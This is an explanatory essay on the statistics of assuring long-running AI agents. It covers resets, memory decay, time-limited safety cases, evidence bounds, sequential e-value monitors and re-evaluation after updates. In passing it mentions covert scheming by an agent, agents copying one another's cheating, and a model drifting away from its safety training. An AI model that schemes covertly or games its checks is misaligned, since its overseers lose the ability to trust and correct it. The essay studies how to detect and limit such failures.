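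Engineers have long restarted programs before they fail. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) described stopping a program gracefully and restarting it at once in a clean internal state. The method was intended for servers meant to run perpetually, which tend to accumulate problems such as unreleased memory. *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* (Garg, Telek and colleagues, 1995) said that a restart "prevents (or at least postpones)" a crash. AI companies have used the same idea. In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with its new Bing chatbot to five turns after long sessions had produced strange and hostile replies.

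If nothing carries over from one reset to the next, resets turn a long deployment into independent episodes, each with the same risk. The table applies this to the three agents from the earlier Weibull example, each of which fails in 1% of 30-day runs.

| Chance of a failure within a year | No resets | Reset every 30 days | Reset every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard (k = 0.5) | 3.4% | 11.7% | 49% |
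| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Rising hazard (k = 2) | 77% | 11.4% | 0.4% |

Resets help a lot if the hazard rises during a run, but they do harm if it falls, because each reset returns the agent to its riskiest hours. For example, the file agent might make most of its mistakes while it is still learning how a company's folders are organized. The company should check when failures or minor mistakes happen within an episode before deciding how often to reset.

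Resets let the company run tests in parallel, but they don't reduce the total amount of testing. Showing that one agent's yearly risk is at most 1 in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, which hourly resets divide into 26 million separate episodes.

Resets also don't make the agent safe indefinitely. They stop the hazard from growing, but every episode repeats the same risk, so the hazards still add up to infinity. Even the agent with a risk of 0.4% a year has only an even chance of going 170 years without a failure.

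All of this assumes that nothing carries over, but most useful agents keep some memory. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, planted facts in simulated work sessions and asked agents about them later. They made 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions with six models and ten memory systems. The models' weights never changed, but accuracy generally fell as sessions accumulated. Some facts disappeared when the agent rewrote its notes. In other cases, similar entries crowded out the right one, or the agent gave an outdated value. Replacing the model that maintained a written memory made the agent lose facts it had kept until then, while memories that retrieved stored entries were almost unaffected.

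These are memory errors, not safety failures, but an outdated note about who owns a folder could lead the file agent to delete that folder. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent can still answer fluently after losing the fact its answer depends on, so the company might not notice the error. Erasing the memory at every reset would solve this, but the company would then have to store the agent's rules and approvals separately, as constraint pinning does.

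Files and other agents can also carry problems across a reset. The agent might write an instruction in a shared folder that its next session follows, or leave a program running, which can degrade over time. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026), which studied AI-written applications in three programming languages, concludes that passing functional tests does not show that they are fit to run for long.

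### Claims with an expiry date

A developer can also limit the period its safety claim covers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this case, a fictional robotics company wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

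The claim applies to a stated model version, supporting software and set of permissions. If any of these changes during the three months, the claim doesn't automatically end, but the company must repeat its checks to re-establish it. Until then, the agent may propose code but not add it to the product.

The case illustrates what such a claim could look like but doesn't show that anyone can support it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the figure of 1 in 10,000, and the evidence for the main controls does not exist yet. Their draft allows a risk of 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal the company did not intend, but assigns all of that risk to harm through product code. This leaves no allowance for harm the agent does directly to the company's systems. Supporting the claim by testing alone would take about 30,000 three-month trials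 without harm, or 7,500 years of operation, so most of the support would have to come from code review and physical limits on the robots.

The agent's work can still cause harm after the claim expires. Code that it writes in the second month may cause a robot to injure someone in the fifth year, and the safety case counts harm over the whole life of the products. Suspending the agent doesn't make robots that have already shipped any safer, so the company would have to audit them and perhaps recall some.

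If the company renews the claim every quarter with a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, the total risk over ten years can reach about 0.4%. If the risk stays at that limit forever, failure is certain eventually. To keep the total below some fixed ε, the company has to shrink the allowance each quarter. It could allow ε/2 in the first quarter, ε/4 in the second, ε/8 in the third and so on, which adds up to ε. But each time the allowance halves, the rule of three requires a clean record twice as long. The allowance shrinks more slowly if it is ε/[k(k + 1)] in quarter k. This also adds up to ε, because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel. The table shows the record needed when ε is 1%.

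| Before quarter | Clean quarters needed, halving allowance | Clean quarters needed, gentler schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 307,200 | 33,000 |
| 40 | 330 trillion | 492,000 |

The deployment cannot supply this evidence through its own operation. If a single agent has run for k quarters without a failure, the rule of three bounds its risk in the next quarter at 3/k, and the sum 3/1 + 3/2 + 3/3 + … is infinite. Running more copies adds evidence faster but increases exposure at the same rate. If N_k copies run in quarter k, and the deployment has already accumulated T_k failure-free agent-quarters, the bound for that quarter is 3 × N_k/T_k. These bounds also have an infinite sum for every rollout schedule in which total operation grows without limit, by a theorem of Abel and Dini on infinite series.

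To justify a fixed limit on risk for all time, the company therefore needs more than a clean operating record. It could increase the number of harmless simulated tests much faster than its use of the agent, or find a reason to believe that the hazard is zero or falling fast enough.

### Letting use grow with the record

Companies often start with a few copies and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how fast companies can do this, using self-driving vehicles as an example. They use conservative Bayesian inference, with θ again the prior probability of perfection. The method gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that can be expected to be failure-free, at a chosen level of confidence, given the record so far. For a given θ, this horizon is a fixed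 multiple of the failure-free operation to date.

| Prior probability of perfection | Horizon at 95% confidence, as a multiple of the record | After one clean year with a constant number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 0.2 | 10 weeks |
| 82% | 1 | 1 year |
| 92% | 5 | 5 years |
| 95% | 100 | 100 years |

Even a θ of 10% is hard to defend for an agent driven by a language model, so a year without failures supports only a few more weeks of operation. A simple shield might justify using one of the lower rows of the table.

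The horizon is measured in total operation, so adding copies uses it up faster. Suppose the multiple is 5 and 20 copies of the file agent have run for a clean month. The company can run the same 20 copies for five more months, or 100 copies for one month. If it instead adds copies at a steady rate from the start, total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon in calendar time is √(5 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1.45 times the time elapsed so far. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a manufacturer has a horizon of 7.2 years after five years of steady production. When it quadruples its production rate, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three years to recover.

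Software can spread much faster than cars. If the number of copies doubles every month, total operation also doubles every month and reaches six times its present level in about 2.6 months. The horizon therefore stays at about 2.6 months no matter how long the clean record becomes.

Early operation is best at exposing faults that cause frequent failures. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions but thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The risk of failure on the first mission is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the second possibility. By Bayes' rule, 1,000 missions without a failure reduce the risk to about 1.5 in 10 million, because a system that failed once in 100 missions would almost certainly have failed by then. But if the assessor's 10% doubt is instead that the system fails once in 10,000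 missions, the same record only reduces the risk from about 10 to 9 in a million.

Bishop and colleagues think it is reasonable for a single early accident to remove all this confidence, since it would be a strong warning. But they say the method becomes inadequate for large fleets, where even acceptable vehicles will eventually have accidents. A larger fleet may also create situations that the earlier record does not cover, such as agents copying one another's cheating.

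### Monitoring without a planned end

A company can monitor a running agent for signs that it is getting worse, but repeating an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. *Who Drifted* (2026) evaluates a common kind of monitor, which compares recent results with a baseline at the 5% significance level after every observation. Among data streams where nothing had changed, the monitor raised a false alarm in 75% on one data set and 67% on another.

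A running likelihood ratio avoids this. Like the sequential test for dangerous capabilities, it compares how probable the results are for a bad agent and for a good one. After n sessions with results x_1 to x_n, the score is

E_n = [P_bad(x_1)/P_good(x_1)] × … × [P_bad(x_n)/P_good(x_n)],

and the monitor raises an alarm when E_n reaches 1/α. As long as the agent is good, the score's average stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that such a guarantee holds whenever people choose to look or stop, and they don't have to fix a sample size in advance.

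Suppose the company counts the wrongful deletions that the file agent attempts and its shield blocks. A good agent makes one such attempt per 1,000 sessions, and a bad agent makes one per 100. Each attempt multiplies the score by 10, and each clean session multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. For a false-alarm risk of 1%, the alarm level is 100. An agent that is bad from the start reaches that level after about 400 sessions on average, having made about four attempts.

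A long good record makes this monitor slow. After 10,000 good sessions the score is typically around 10^(−29), and if the agent then turns bad, the score takes over 5,000 more sessions to reach the alarm level. The company can fix this by starting an additional score every day and giving the one from day k a false-alarm allowance of α/[k(k + 1)]. The total risk of a false alarm is still at most α. On day 365 the alarm level is about 13 million, but a new score reaches it after only about 1,250 bad sessions, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the level. Shrinking the allowance for false alarms therefore adds little delay, although shrinking an allowance for failures would require a prohibitive amount of evidence.

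Such tests are already being used or studied for several kinds of model. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies one to models that predict whether borrowers will repay, and restarts the test's score to detect later changes. For language models, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method called E-valuator. A second model scores the unfinished run after every step, and the monitor compares how likely those scores are in failed runs with how likely they are in successful ones. Developers must estimate both likelihoods from a sample of past runs, so the guarantee holds only with high probability over that sample.

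An alarm limits how long a bad agent keeps running, but it may not sound in time to prevent the first irreversible failure. If the shield misses one wrongful deletion in 100, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of the bad agent's first four attempts succeeds before the alarm. When the only warning sign is the disaster itself, as with the counter in the Boeing 787, the monitor cannot prevent it.

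Barrett and colleagues address the delay by checking the agent's code before it enters the product. If they detect a problem later, they withdraw everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version. The company could similarly hold the file agent's deletions in a recycling folder for a week, so that the monitor has time to raise an alarm while people can still restore the files.

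### Evidence after an update

All four arrangements rely on a record, and the record belongs to a particular agent doing a particular kind of work.

| Change | What remains of the earlier evidence |
|---|---|
| More work of the same kind | All of it, if the extra copies don't affect one another |
| New users or new kinds of work | As much as the company can justify by comparing the old and new work |
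| New model | Little for the agent, but a guarantee for a shield that allows for any model still holds |
| New summariser or memory system | Little for long runs, because the agent may lose different rules and facts |
| New tool or permission | Little for actions that use it, and the company must check the shield again |

Some evidence from testing an earlier version may still apply to a new one if the assessor has good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated an example for self-driving cars, in which an assessor wants 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers and has prior beliefs favourable enough that 69 million miles without a death are sufficient. A new version needs no further road tests if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, but it needs about 19 million more miles without a death if the assessor is only 99% certain.

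The old record is worth even less when there is more doubt about whether it still applies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about as much as 120 clean summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. They leave changes to the system itself to future work. A new language model is probably a harder case than a new season, since nobody can list what has changed in it.

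If each version is allowed a failure rate up to 10% higher than the last, the rate can be 6.7 times the original after twenty updates, even though every comparison looked acceptable. The company should therefore also compare each version with the original.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a stricter rule for systems that keep changing themselves. The system may install a new version only if fresh tests show that it is better than the current one. For each test case, let X be the new version's score minus the current version's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The system keeps a running product that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each test case, where λ is between 0 and 1. It installs the kth candidate only if this product reaches k(k + 1)/δ. The probability that it ever installs a version no better than the one it replaces is then at most δ,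 however many updates it makes.

In 2,000 simulated series of 40 proposals each, a system that installed whatever looked better on eight test cases made at least one such mistake in 76.5% of the series. The stricter rule made none, but it used about nine times as many test cases. An ordinary 5% test of each proposal also made none, so this experiment did not show the benefit of the shrinking allowance. In another calculation, the shrinking allowance left only a 5% chance of recognising a small real improvement at the tenth attempt, compared with 29% under the 5% test.

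If the evidence from one attempt also has a fixed maximum strength, the system will install only finitely many updates, much as the strict gates that Scrivens studied reject nearly all safe changes. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the allowance would allow updates again but lose the lifetime guarantee. Because their rule concerns average scores, it could also approve a version that sorts files slightly better but empties the archive once in a million sessions.

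Agents whose weights change while they work have no fixed version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a model might lose its safety training this way. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less. Such changes are harder to undo than those in the self-evolving agents discussed earlier, which change their notes and tools. A developer can delete a bad note but doesn't know how to reliably remove an unwanted behavior from the weights. The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and re-evaluating it when it crosses those limits, but says that none of its proposals is fully developed.

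The company can avoid the problem by letting a copy of the file agent learn while the tested version keeps working. It would then treat the copy as a proposed update and test it before switching to it. The agent would learn from its users more slowly, but the company would always know which version its evidence applies to.
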